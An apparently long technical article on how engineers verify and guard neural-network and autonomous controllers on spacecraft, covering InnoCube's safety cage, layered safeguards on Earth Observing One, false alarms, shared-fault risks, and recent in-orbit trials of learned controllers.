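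A filter can also keep a craft safe but prevent it from finishing its job. If a controller keeps steering towards a target on the far side of a forbidden zone, the craft could stay at the boundary until it runs out of propellant, unless engineers have also listed wasted propellant as a danger.

Planning software needs a different check than a controller that makes one proposal at a time, because many planners try another option when a monitor rejects the first. According to Wan and colleagues, if a monitor wrongly accepts 5 percent of dangerous plans and its errors are independent, a planner that submits ten dangerous plans has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through, and one that submits 50 has a 92 percent chance. They recommend controlling the chance that the set of permitted commands contains a dangerous one, because retrying doesn't increase that chance.

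### Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions

Switches and filters act on dangers that engineers have described in advance. Another kind of monitor checks for signs that a learned controller is operating in conditions unlike those in its training or is about to perform badly.

Hobbs and colleagues built such a monitor, called a watchdog, for the neural network that pointed a small satellite while avoiding the Sun. They used simulations to relate activity inside the network to its later performance. The watchdog estimated the chance of meeting the pointing requirements and scored how unfamiliar the situation was. On data from the flight, the estimated chance began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

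But the satellite had correctly turned away from its target to keep its sensor clear of the Sun. A safeguard that replaced the controller whenever predicted pointing fell might have interfered with that decision. The unfamiliarity score rightly stayed low throughout, so this flight didn't test whether the watchdog would recognise strange conditions. That ability is hard to establish because, as *GURU* (2026) notes, a model's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most.

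### InnoCube's safety cage

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by two German universities and launched in January 2025. In October that year, a neural network trained in simulation began turning it in orbit. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Safety Cage" used in the experiment.

The team began with a formal analysis of how the system could fail and how serious each failure would be. The main danger was a spin faster than 20 degrees per second, which could strain the satellite's flexible antennas, disrupt communications and make it harder to keep the solar panels facing the Sun. A faulty controller could cause such a spin through the reaction wheels or the electromagnets that push against Earth's magnetic field. Turning off the wheels could also cause one, because their stored momentum would pass to the satellite.

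| Quantity | Final limit |
|---|---|
| Spin of the satellite | 20 degrees per second around each axis |
| Wheel speed | 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) on two axes, 700 on the long axis |
| Change in wheel speed | 100 rpm per second |
| Length of an experiment | 15 minutes |

The safety limits worked in two ways. The software reduced excessive wheel commands to the limit. A separate monitoring program compared the satellite's measurements with the limits and switched off the neural network if any measurement exceeded its limit. The satellite then sent no commands to its wheels or magnets. After a while it turned the wheels off to save power and waited for an operator to reset it.

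Based on the published figures for the satellite's wheels and mass, a wheel at full speed could spin InnoCube at about 175 degrees per second around its long axis. The 700 rpm limit on that axis reduces this to about 24, and the 1,500 rpm limit on the other two axes allows only about 12. The team first set the long-axis limit at 500 rpm, which would have allowed about 17. After the team raised it to 700, the wheel limit alone could no longer keep the satellite below 20 degrees per second, so the direct limit on spin mattered more.

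The monitor could detect a runaway turn quickly enough. At the greatest permitted wheel acceleration, the satellite's spin around its long axis could grow by about 3.5 degrees per second every second. If the monitor checked once a second, as the control loop did, it would catch the turn at under 24 degrees per second. However, turning off a wheel that had reached 700 rpm while the satellite was still would also set the satellite spinning at about 24 degrees per second, which is slightly over the limit but far below 175.

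The 15-minute limit also addressed dangers that build up slowly, such as disturbances loading momentum into the wheels, and kept power use down.

The cage never intervened during the experiments. That is a good sign for the controller, but it means the experiments did not test the cage's response. The team had retrained the network to favor spins below 10 degrees per second, partly to avoid triggering the cage.

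Engineers can test a safeguard by commanding something it should prevent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on a modified F-16. As the aircraft approached a limit, the software gradually blended the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre. It enforced every limit in 14 test scenarios over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break one. InnoCube's operators could run a gentler test by temporarily lowering the satellite's turn-rate limit to 5 degrees per second and commanding a turn at 6, which would not endanger the satellite even if the safeguard failed.

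### When doing nothing is safe

Idling suited InnoCube because it has solar panels on all four long sides, so it collects more power than it uses even while tumbling. It was in an orbit about 520 kilometres up, with nothing nearby to hit, and nobody urgently needed it to point anywhere. Operators could wait for the next radio contact and work out what had gone wrong.

A spacecraft keeps moving after it stops sending commands. If a craft went idle 50 metres from a satellite while approaching it at half a metre per second, it would reach it 100 seconds later. A lander that shut down its engine while hovering 100 metres above Mars would hit the ground in about seven seconds, at roughly 27 metres per second. Parker Solar Probe's heat shield would drift out of position if its attitude control went idle near the Sun.

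Safe mode, the traditional response to an equipment failure, helps only if the spacecraft's current path is safe. Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* gives the example of a spacecraft that loses a thruster and hits an asteroid.

A close approach needs an active backup, such as braking or retreating along a path known to be clear. Europe's ATV rehearsed its escape manoeuvre before going near the space station. During a landing, the lander may reach a point where it has too little fuel to climb away and the only safe response is to land. The backup must then do most of the main controller's job and needs nearly as much evidence, so it no longer saves the team much work.

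### Autonomous Sciencecraft's layers

The Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One could make many more kinds of mistake than a pointing controller, so its designers used several overlapping protections. Before flight, experts on each part of the satellite listed the ways in which the software might harm it. This was the review that covered more than 80 potential hazards. For each one, the team considered a safeguard at four levels and built every safeguard that took a reasonable amount of effort. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, give two examples:

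| Layer | An instrument stays on too long | An instrument faces the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| People on the ground | Check that an "off" command follows soon enough | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive, which carries out the plan | Turns the instrument off after too long | Refuses to turn the satellite while the covers are open |
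| Basic flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in safe mode |

The autonomy software ran on the data recorder's processor, not the main one, and a program between the two processors could cut off its commands. The designers still acknowledged that the basic flight software's fault protection was "not foolproof" and tried to avoid relying on it.

The layers were not fully independent. According to Chien, engineers automatically generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's specifications. The satellite's Hyperion instrument could safely run for up to 19 minutes. If someone had entered 29 in the specifications, both the planner and a check generated from them would have accepted a 25-minute run. The basic flight software would have been more likely to catch the mistake, because it measured the instrument's temperature directly.

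According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, measurements sometimes reached the executive too slowly for it to check commands that had to go out at an exact time. The team left out several checks on those commands, so the executive sent them much as an ordinary stored sequence would.

### False alarms

By July 2005, the Autonomous Sciencecraft had had about 25 anomalies in 22 months, four of which led to lost pictures. The most common cause of the anomalies was a wrong model of the satellite, and some of the wrong models were in the safeguards.

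In July 2004, for example, one of the executive's rules stopped it from sending pictures to the ground. The rule required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at their normal operating levels before the executive switched the transmitter on, but they reached those levels only after it was on. The ground testbed had no transmitter and always reported the "on" values, so the rule had passed every test. Operators sent the pictures by hand. Another rule kept the executive from erasing the pictures before they reached the ground, so none were lost.

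Earlier that year, the executive had cancelled image analysis because a single record wrongly showed that the previous step had failed. Tran and colleagues suggested checking more than one record before deciding. They dealt with the transmitter problem by deleting the faulty rule. That was reasonable, but a team that deletes rules whenever they cause trouble will eventually remove one the spacecraft needs.

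InnoCube could easily have had false alarms too. Its measured wheel speeds sometimes jumped by more than 150 rpm even though the wheels had not changed speed, mostly when they were turning slowly. A jump of 185 rpm on the long-axis wheel at 350 rpm would have given a reading of 535 rpm, above the original 500 rpm limit. Requiring three high readings in a row would prevent a single bad reading from triggering an alarm, but with one reading a second, a runaway wheel could gain another 200 rpm during that delay.

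Better sensors can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, but adjusting the threshold usually trades one for the other. Wan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any safeguard can do. Take two situations, one in which a command is safe and one in which it is dangerous. Let α be the chance of permitting the command when it is dangerous, β the chance of blocking it when it is safe, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the sensor readings distinguish the two situations. Then

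α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the readings are identical in both situations, δ is 0. A safeguard that permits the dangerous command at most 1 percent of the time must then block the safe one at least 99 percent of the time. If δ is 0.5, it must still block the safe one at least 49 percent of the time. False alarms were acceptable on InnoCube because each one would only have ended a short experiment. During a landing, a false alarm might cause a crash.

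### When one fault defeats both

A backup offers much less protection if the same fault can make both it and the main controller fail. Ariane 5's standby unit ran the same program as its active one, and DART's collision avoidance used the same bad navigation data as the rest of the spacecraft.

The earlier example of a one-in-10,000 risk assumed that the safeguard missed one dangerous command in 100, whatever the cause. Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a faulty gyroscope, and that the safeguard misses all of these because it uses the same gyroscope. The chance of a dangerous spin on each turn rises to about one in 900. Even if the safeguard caught every other dangerous command, the chance would fall only to one in 1,000.

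InnoCube's cage was only partly independent of the neural network it limited. During the experiments, the network estimated the satellite's orientation from the gyroscope alone, and the cage used the same gyroscope to measure the satellite's spin. If the gyroscope had frozen at zero, the network might have kept commanding a turn while the cage measured no spin. The wheel-speed limit offered some protection because it relied on a different measurement. But the cage was part of the same attitude-control software as the network, so a crash of the computer running that software could have stopped both.

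The usual defence is to give the two systems separate sensors, separate computers and, where possible, separate teams. Separately written programs can still share a mistake, as the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed. It helps more if the backup solves an easier problem. Checking that an instrument is below a certain temperature takes much less knowledge than planning a day's observations, and gives programmers fewer chances to make the same error.

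A simple safeguard is also easier to verify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for more confidence in the monitoring parts than in the machine-learning component they protect, and suggests keeping machine learning out of the monitoring parts. A team that uses a second neural network to supervise the first may end up with two systems it can't verify.

### Safe but wrong

Safeguards can protect a spacecraft from a bad controller, but they don't show that the controller makes good decisions. For example, a controller that slowly turned InnoCube in the wrong direction for 15 minutes would have stayed within every safety limit. The Autonomous Sciencecraft could have photographed only clouds without endangering the satellite.

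Protecting the spacecraft is often enough for an experiment, because the team can learn from a new controller's mistakes without losing the satellite. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that a safeguard should add to engineers' confidence in a controller, not replace it. If a mission's success depends on the software picking the right landing site or completing a docking, its managers also need evidence that the software chooses well.

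## What the first learned controllers in orbit have shown

Testing whether a controller makes good decisions requires letting it make them. Until 2025, nearly all the evidence about learned controllers came from the ground. Since then, neural networks have turned a German satellite, flown a robot around the International Space Station and chosen where an American satellite should point. A fourth network, trained partly in orbit, has helped a satellite track the Moon.

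Hand-written autonomy can do a great deal. Starling's visual navigation, for example, uses classical estimation and no machine learning. But Whitney (2025) argues that past a certain point, improving such methods takes substantial manual effort. Training a controller moves much of that effort to a computer.

### How training produces a controller

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score called a reward after each one, and gradually adjusts the neural network that chooses the actions to raise the score. InnoCube, the small German satellite with the safety cage, carries a typical network trained this way. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers, including the satellite's pointing error, spin and wheel speeds, and outputs a torque for each of the three reaction wheels. Between input and output, it has three layers of 64 units, each of which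 adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve. A network of this shape has about 11,000 weights, all set by training.

The designers choose the reward. Djebko and colleagues measured the pointing error as E = 1 − cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the satellite's attitude and its target. The main part of the reward depends on what happened in the last second:

- If the error shrank, the reward is e^(−E/0.14), which rises towards 1 as the satellite nears its target.
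- If the error grew, but by less than it did the second before, the reward is about −0.9 to −1.
- If the error grew by at least as much as before, the reward is e^(−E/0.14) − 2.
- Within one degree of the target, the reward can reach 21, and is highest when the satellite is almost still.

At 90 degrees from the target, turning toward it therefore earns a reward of 0.12, and turning away at an increasing rate earns -1.88. The team also subtracted penalties for spinning, especially above 10 degrees per second, and for abrupt changes of command. Without the penalty for abrupt changes, the network might have collected reward by jerking the wheels back and forth.

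The final round of training lasted a billion simulated seconds, or almost 32 years. The team kept changing the simulated satellite so that the network couldn't specialise in one version, a technique called domain randomisation. They varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent on each axis and made its sensors noisier than the real ones had been in tests.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a trained network usually stays fixed in flight and gives the same command whenever it receives the same readings, so engineers can replay its decisions on the ground.

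### Why its record is harder to interpret

InnoCube's standard controller is a formula with two main settings. In simplified form, its torque is

−k₁ × (pointing error) − k₂ × (rate of spin)

An engineer can see from this that the torque always pushes the satellite back towards its target, pushes harder when the error is bigger, and resists spinning. The engineer can't find a neural network's response to a 40-degree error in any one line of its code, because the response depends on thousands of weights at once. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the mathematical methods for proving what a network will do still work only for small problems over short periods.

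Networks also tend to do well on cases between their training examples and badly on cases beyond them. In its final training, InnoCube's network started each simulated turn with a spin of up to 5 degrees per second around each axis. On 13 December 2025 it took over the real satellite at 6.16 degrees per second around one axis and handled the faster spin. The simulated satellite had probably reached such speeds partway through turns, so this was only slightly outside the network's training. The network has no built-in indication of when a case is too far outside that training. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), a report on research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), lists this brittleness and the networks' opaqueness among the barriers to trust.

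A third difficulty is that retraining changes the controller's behaviour without changing the program. InnoCube's software reads its neural network from a file of about 105 kilobytes, and operators can store several such files on board and switch between them by command.

ECSS issued a machine-learning handbook in 2024. As InnoCube's team applied it, the approach starts from the satellite rather than the network. Engineers list the ways the function could fail, rate how serious each failure would be, and surround the learned part with a safety cage of fixed rules. They can verify those rules by ordinary methods, which makes qualification manageable. They still need evidence from simulation and flight that the network points the satellite well, and Djebko and colleagues want formal verification to supplement the cage.

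### What each network decided

News reports tend to say that an AI "controlled a satellite", but the networks had quite different jobs.

| Trial | What the learned part produced | What conventional software still did |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube | A torque for each reaction wheel | Estimated the attitude and enforced limits |
| Astrobee, on the space station | The total push and twist on the robot | Turned these into settings for the fans |
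| Aerospace Corporation CubeSat | The next direction to point | Steered the satellite to that direction |
| Caltech's Moon tracker | A map of which pixels show the Moon | Everything from the map to the wheels |

When a network only picks directions, other software sets the torque on the wheels. Its success at picking directions is therefore no evidence that it, or a network like it, could control the wheels directly.

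### InnoCube

On 30 October 2025, during a pass over the ground station, operators used InnoCube's network to turn the satellite. The satellite started about 149 degrees from its target, rotating at almost three degrees per second, and settled in 114 seconds. The team counted it as settled once every axis had stayed within one degree of the target for at least 15 seconds. It then stayed within 0.7 degrees for the remaining 276 seconds of the record. The goal of an earlier European project on the satellite OPS-SAT was to have a network adjust a standard controller's commands, but full control by AI never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

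In December, the team flew a retrained network in unattended sessions. On 15 December the satellite made six turns of different sizes. On 17 December it made seven, six of them the same 120-degree turn from near rest. The operators repeated this turn without first turning the satellite back, by telling the software each time that its current attitude was 120 degrees from the target. All 13 turns settled within one degree.

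Simulations of the same turns, run later from the flight's starting conditions, predicted the accuracy well but not the time. The six identical turns took 44 to 96 seconds each in orbit, compared with 36 to 38 in simulation. Across all 13 turns, the average was about 75 seconds in orbit and 42 in simulation.

The reaction wheels explain at least part of the difference. After being switched on, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond to commands, and the delay varied by wheel and session. A wheel could also stop responding near zero speed and then suddenly jump. On 8 December this happened twice in a row to one wheel, and the turn took 132 seconds. The simulator included none of this behaviour. The team chose not to add it and retrain the network because they wanted to see whether the network could handle a satellite that differed from the simulated one.

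The most valuable result of the trial is that the network tolerated a delay in a wheel's start. It could do so partly because it received fresh readings every second, so when the wheel did start, the network could work from wherever the satellite had drifted. Many hand-written controllers would also tolerate such a delay. The result provides little evidence about how the network would handle a fault that feedback can't repair, such as a wheel that never starts.

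InnoCube's standard controller attempted the same two sets of turns and met the one-degree limit in only 5 of 13. The team had to relax the limit to 1.8 degrees for one set and 2 degrees for the other to count all of its turns as settled. The standard controller's commands were smoother than the network's, however. The network had trained specifically to get within one degree, whereas the standard controller was built for less precise pointing and nobody had retuned it after launch. The satellite's navigation payload needed its antennas pointed only to within about 90 degrees, and its laser reflector to within 17. Djebko and colleagues present the comparison as context, not as a test of which controller is better. A fairer test would give an engineer a few weeks to tune the standard controller for one-degree pointing.

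A bigger caveat is that the one-degree figure measures how closely the network followed the satellite's own attitude estimate, not how accurately the satellite pointed. InnoCube has no star tracker, and its other sensors couldn't provide a continuous, accurate attitude, so during the experiments the software estimated attitude by adding up the gyroscope's readings. If the gyroscope reads slightly high, the software overestimates how far the satellite has turned, and the error grows every second. A steady error of 0.01 degrees per second, about the size of the typical variation on any axis in the team's vacuum-chamber tests, would add up to nearly three degrees over the 276 seconds that the satellite held its target in October, but the telemetry would still show an error below one degree.

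That is a reasonable choice for testing the controller alone, since a perfect controller with a poor sensor would drift in the same way. But a customer who wants to photograph a particular town needs the other number.

InnoCube's flights show that a network trained only in simulation can drive a real satellite's wheels through short turns, even with wheel faults it never trained on. They don't show that it would rarely fail. Thirteen successes would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in five even if every turn had been different, and six were the same. The flights also don't show whether the network could run the satellite for a day. Each unattended session lasted at most 15 minutes, while a manoeuvre that also uses the electromagnets to take momentum out of the wheels needs more than 33 minutes. The team plans to try such a manoeuvre next.

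### Astrobee

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres across, that flies inside the International Space Station. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced Astrobee's usual motion control with a neural network. This network controlled both position and attitude, while InnoCube's controlled only attitude. Both teams claim a first, and both can be right, because the Astrobee team flew a robot inside the station and the InnoCube team turned a satellite in open space.

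The training ran 10,000 simulated robots at once. They began with an easy task, moving to a point half a metre away without turning. Each robot that did well enough moved up through 22 levels, with more distant goals, larger turns and a less predictable mass. This gradual schedule is called a curriculum, and it made an enormous difference:

| Network | Success in simulation | Tested on the robot |
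|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 10 percent | No |
| Curriculum with small changes of mass | 92 percent | On the ground and on the station |
| Curriculum with large changes of mass | 95 percent | No |

An attempt counted as a success if the robot finished within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal. Even by that generous standard, the network that flew failed in about one in twelve simulated attempts. That performance would be inadequate for docking a cargo spacecraft, but it is tolerable for a small robot in a cabin.

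Before the flight, the team ran the network in NASA's Astrobee simulator, which uses the same control code as the robot. They then tested it on a real Astrobee floating over a granite table, with and without its robotic arm. The table allowed only sideways movement and rotation around one axis, so the network could not move a real robot in every direction until it was used on the station. There, the robot undocked, turned, moved to new positions and docked again. The undocking fell short of its half-metre target, but by less than the 10 centimetres allowed. The same network had reached the target in NASA's simulator.

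If the robot flew each of those four kinds of manoeuvre once, four successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in two. A network that fails one time in twelve would complete all four about 70 percent of the time. The flight results are therefore consistent with the simulated success rate but do very little to confirm it.

The team had no time to try the other two networks on the station. Stewart and colleagues wrote that they believed their remaining simulation results would have held up there. That is a reasonable guess, because the simulator had predicted one network's behaviour fairly well, but it isn't flight evidence for the other two. The network trained on large changes of mass has never controlled a real robot, on the ground or in space. It did slightly better in simulation, though, and a supplier might be tempted to offer it as an improved version of a flight-proven controller.

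The station flight showed that a network trained in simulation can fly basic manoeuvres in weightlessness, within loose tolerances. Astrobee moves by blowing cabin air with electric fans, so the flight did not test control with thrusters in a vacuum.

### The Aerospace Corporation's CubeSat

The Aerospace Corporation's network, which grew out of AFRL's research programme, had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It couldn't do both when the Sun was too close to the assigned direction.

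In orbit, the network kept the sensor pointed at its target while the Sun was far enough from the sensor's line of sight. As the Sun got closer to that line, the network correctly turned the sensor away, even though this meant missing the pointing requirement.

Much of this success was due to the ten ground tests on the flight processor, which had revealed that commands were being sent too often and that the pointing directions were being miscalculated. In orbit, the miscalculation could have sent the satellite to the wrong attitude even if the network had made all the right choices, and with few flight opportunities there would have been little time to find the cause.

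Hobbs and colleagues found close agreement between the flight and their simulations, but they ran those simulations after the flight, starting from the satellite's actual position and motion. This was a sensible way to check the model of the satellite, since nobody can know the exact starting conditions days in advance. They write that preflight tests are useful mainly for showing trends and the range of likely results. A forecast would still be a harder test. It would involve freezing the simulator, running it from thousands of possible starts, and publishing the expected range of pointing errors and Sun angles before the flight, so that anyone could see whether the results fell outside it.

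The flight shows that one network made the right trade-off in one real conflict between two goals. By the zero-failure formula, a single success is consistent with almost any failure rate. Hobbs and colleagues left a full account of the satellite's runtime safeguards for a later paper, so their results don't establish whether a safeguard contributed to the success by changing any of the network's commands.

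### The military announcements of 2026

On 28 July 2026, AFRL (2026) announced that a neural network had controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. Operators had uploaded the network to the satellite after launch.

This is probably the flight that Hobbs and colleagues describe. In both accounts, a neural network chose a CubeSat's orientation, and its task combined pointing at an objective with avoiding something else. The Aerospace Corporation's network came from AFRL research, and one of the paper's authors works at AFRL. But Hobbs and colleagues don't name their satellite or give a flight date, so the match isn't certain. Until AFRL or the Aerospace Corporation settles the question, it is safer to count the two accounts as one flight.

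A week later, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT made the network's role sound broader than AFRL had described. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Военные США впервые передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту прямо на орбите*, wrote that the algorithm had taken over the satellite's "bus", which the article explained handles orientation, power, communications and temperature. A reader could easily conclude that the network ran all four, but AFRL's announcement and the article's own subheading describe control of the satellite's orientation. So does Kuper's *US Air Force demonstrates AI control of satellite in orbit*, the news article that iXBT cites.

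In a second announcement, on 24 August, Shield AI (2026), a company that makes software for military aircraft, reported that its Hivemind program had run on a satellite belonging to NOVI Space. Hivemind planned work for a group of six satellites, one real and five simulated, and balanced picture-taking against battery charge, pointing and the health of the spacecraft. In 24 hours the real satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands. The satellite's operator, the task and the length of the trial all suggest that this flight was separate from the one in the first announcement, although AFRL helps to run the programme that funded some of the software and an AFRL adviser praised the work in the release.

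The company calls Hivemind an "AI pilot" but doesn't say whether a trained network made these decisions, so we can't assume the flight tested a learned controller. The flight is better evidence about supervision, because a second program, SAFE, from the simulation company Sedaro, approved each of the 189 commands before the satellite carried it out. Sedaro says SAFE had run on a NOVI satellite in an earlier demonstration.

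Shield AI didn't report how many commands SAFE rejected. Hivemind may have proposed 190 and had one rejected, or proposed 2,000 and had most of them rejected. The commands that were carried out weren't necessarily good ones, either. The one performance improvement the release reports, a rise of 8 percentage points in the satellite's success at starting contacts through the Iridium network, came from a separate experiment with Sedaro's software.

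The approval step may also be less independent than it looks. SAFE checks commands using a simulation of the spacecraft, and Shield AI had chosen Sedaro's simulation platform as its main environment for developing and testing Hivemind for space. If both simulations overestimated how fast the battery charges, Hivemind could plan too many pictures and SAFE could approve them.

The flight proves that Hivemind and SAFE can work together on a real satellite for a day and produce commands the satellite can carry out. Coordination between six real satellites, with real delays and lost messages, remains untested.

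### A model that didn't exist before launch

Spacecraft software is usually finished and tested before launch, but a team from Caltech and the Aerospace Corporation launched a CubeSat before finishing its software. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report that the satellite trained an image-recognition network on board and then used it to stay pointed at the Moon. Other satellites had already trained models in orbit, but on less powerful kinds of processor.

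On the ground, the team had taught the network general visual features by training it to imitate a larger network on about 14 million pictures. The satellite then photographed the Moon with an infrared camera and sent the pictures down. People marked the Moon in 40 of them and sent the labels back up. On 8 August 2025, the satellite trained the network on these labelled pictures for about 13 minutes.

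The finished network scored more than 0.9 on a measure of overlap between the regions it marked and those people had marked, where 1 is a perfect match. The team had set aside eight of the 40 pictures for testing.

Using the network to steer the spacecraft was harder than training it. The software found the centre of the region marked as the Moon, smoothed its movement with a standard filter, and sent a turn command to the attitude control system.

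| Date of run | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | The program crashed |
| 10 December | The filter's estimates diverged |
| 6, 9 and 10 January 2026 | The satellite swung past the Moon and back |
| 26 and 30 January | Stable tracking, with an average error of 7 and then 14 pixels |

The satellite retrained its network on 15 December and used the same weights in all five January runs, three bad and two good. The difference was in the conventional software. The camera had been storing four pictures, taken at one a second, so the satellite was reacting to an old view of the Moon. A setting that should have been 1 had also been left at 2 by accident, so the satellite turned by 20 pixels when the Moon was 10 pixels off centre. The team cut the store to one picture, doubled the picture rate and reduced the setting, eventually to a half.

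The flight record "AI tracker failed five times, then succeeded twice" would be true, but it would lead readers to blame the wrong part for the failures. Crediting the final success to the network alone would be just as misleading.

A ground test had prevented a worse problem. When the team trained the network on a duplicate of the flight equipment, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds because training drew current in very short spikes that exceeded what the satellite's power system could supply. Earlier power tests had not revealed this. They had used a calculation that consumed more electricity on average, and everyone had assumed that this made them representative. The team switched the computer from its 20-watt mode to its 15-watt mode.

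That test could check the training process but not the network it would later produce, because the pictures used to train that network didn't exist yet. For software of this kind, engineers can qualify the training program before launch, along with a test that each new network must pass and a safeguard for when the test misses something. Eight pictures make a weak acceptance test for anything more important than following the Moon.

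People had plenty of time to check the networks before the satellite used them. It trained the first in August but didn't steer with it until late November, and it used the second three weeks after training. The satellite also had no engine, and its antennas could reach the ground from almost any attitude, so a wrong turn would have done little harm. Onboard learning is more difficult when a spacecraft is far from Earth and has to rely on a network within hours of training it. Hobbs and colleagues expect such a spacecraft to depend mostly on safeguards and monitors for safety, and say that engineers have yet to work out how to verify this kind of learning.

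Caltech's trial showed that a satellite can train a small image-recognition model in orbit, using labels supplied by people, and that the model can be good enough to guide conventional steering. People wrote and corrected the steering software, so the trial doesn't show that a satellite can learn to steer. Sending up labels instead of new weights saved radio time, because the labels took up 172 kilobytes and the weights would have taken up 6.5 megabytes.

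### Which network has the flight record

InnoCube's first success and its December results came from two different networks. After October, the team changed the reward, trained for another billion steps and uploaded a new weights file. The operators had also relaxed the limits on wheel speed and acceleration. The program that runs the network could stay the same, so a log that recorded only the program's version number would not distinguish the two networks. A useful log has to identify the weights file used for each manoeuvre and the limits in force at the time.

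When engineers change hand-written software, they can trace which functions the change affects and still rely on the flight record for the rest. This is rarely possible after retraining a network. Every output of InnoCube's network depends on shared weights, and training can adjust all of them. Djebko and colleagues mention that a larger penalty for abrupt changes would make the network's commands gentler. But the new network might also settle more slowly, or overshoot on a turn that the old one handled well, and nobody could tell by comparing the two networks' weights.

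Astrobee's three networks had the same structure and were trained in the same simulator with the same reward, but their success rates ranged from 10 to 95 percent because their training tasks differed. The surrounding code would have a good flight record even if the robot were loaded with the worst network, so that record is not evidence that a network works well.

After retraining, the count of successful decisions should therefore go back to zero for the whole network. The team can still build on its earlier ground work. It can rerun the old simulations in a few days, add the exact conditions of every earlier flight, and look for any case in which the new network does worse. It can also keep the flight evidence for the parts that didn't change, such as the program that runs the network and its connections to the sensors and wheels, along with what it has learned about the wheels' recurring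 problems.

InnoCube's team has flown two networks from the same line of training, and both worked, which is also slight evidence for the training method. After two successes, Laplace's rule of succession, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, would give the next network a three in four chance of working, as long as its task resembles the earlier ones. Those odds are encouraging for an experiment with a safety cage around it, but far too low for a spacecraft whose survival depends on the network.

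Frequent updates make the problem worse. Hobbs and colleagues expect a stage when engineers keep training networks on the ground with new flight data and periodically send up improved versions. If a satellite received a new network every month, the one in control would never have flown for more than a month.
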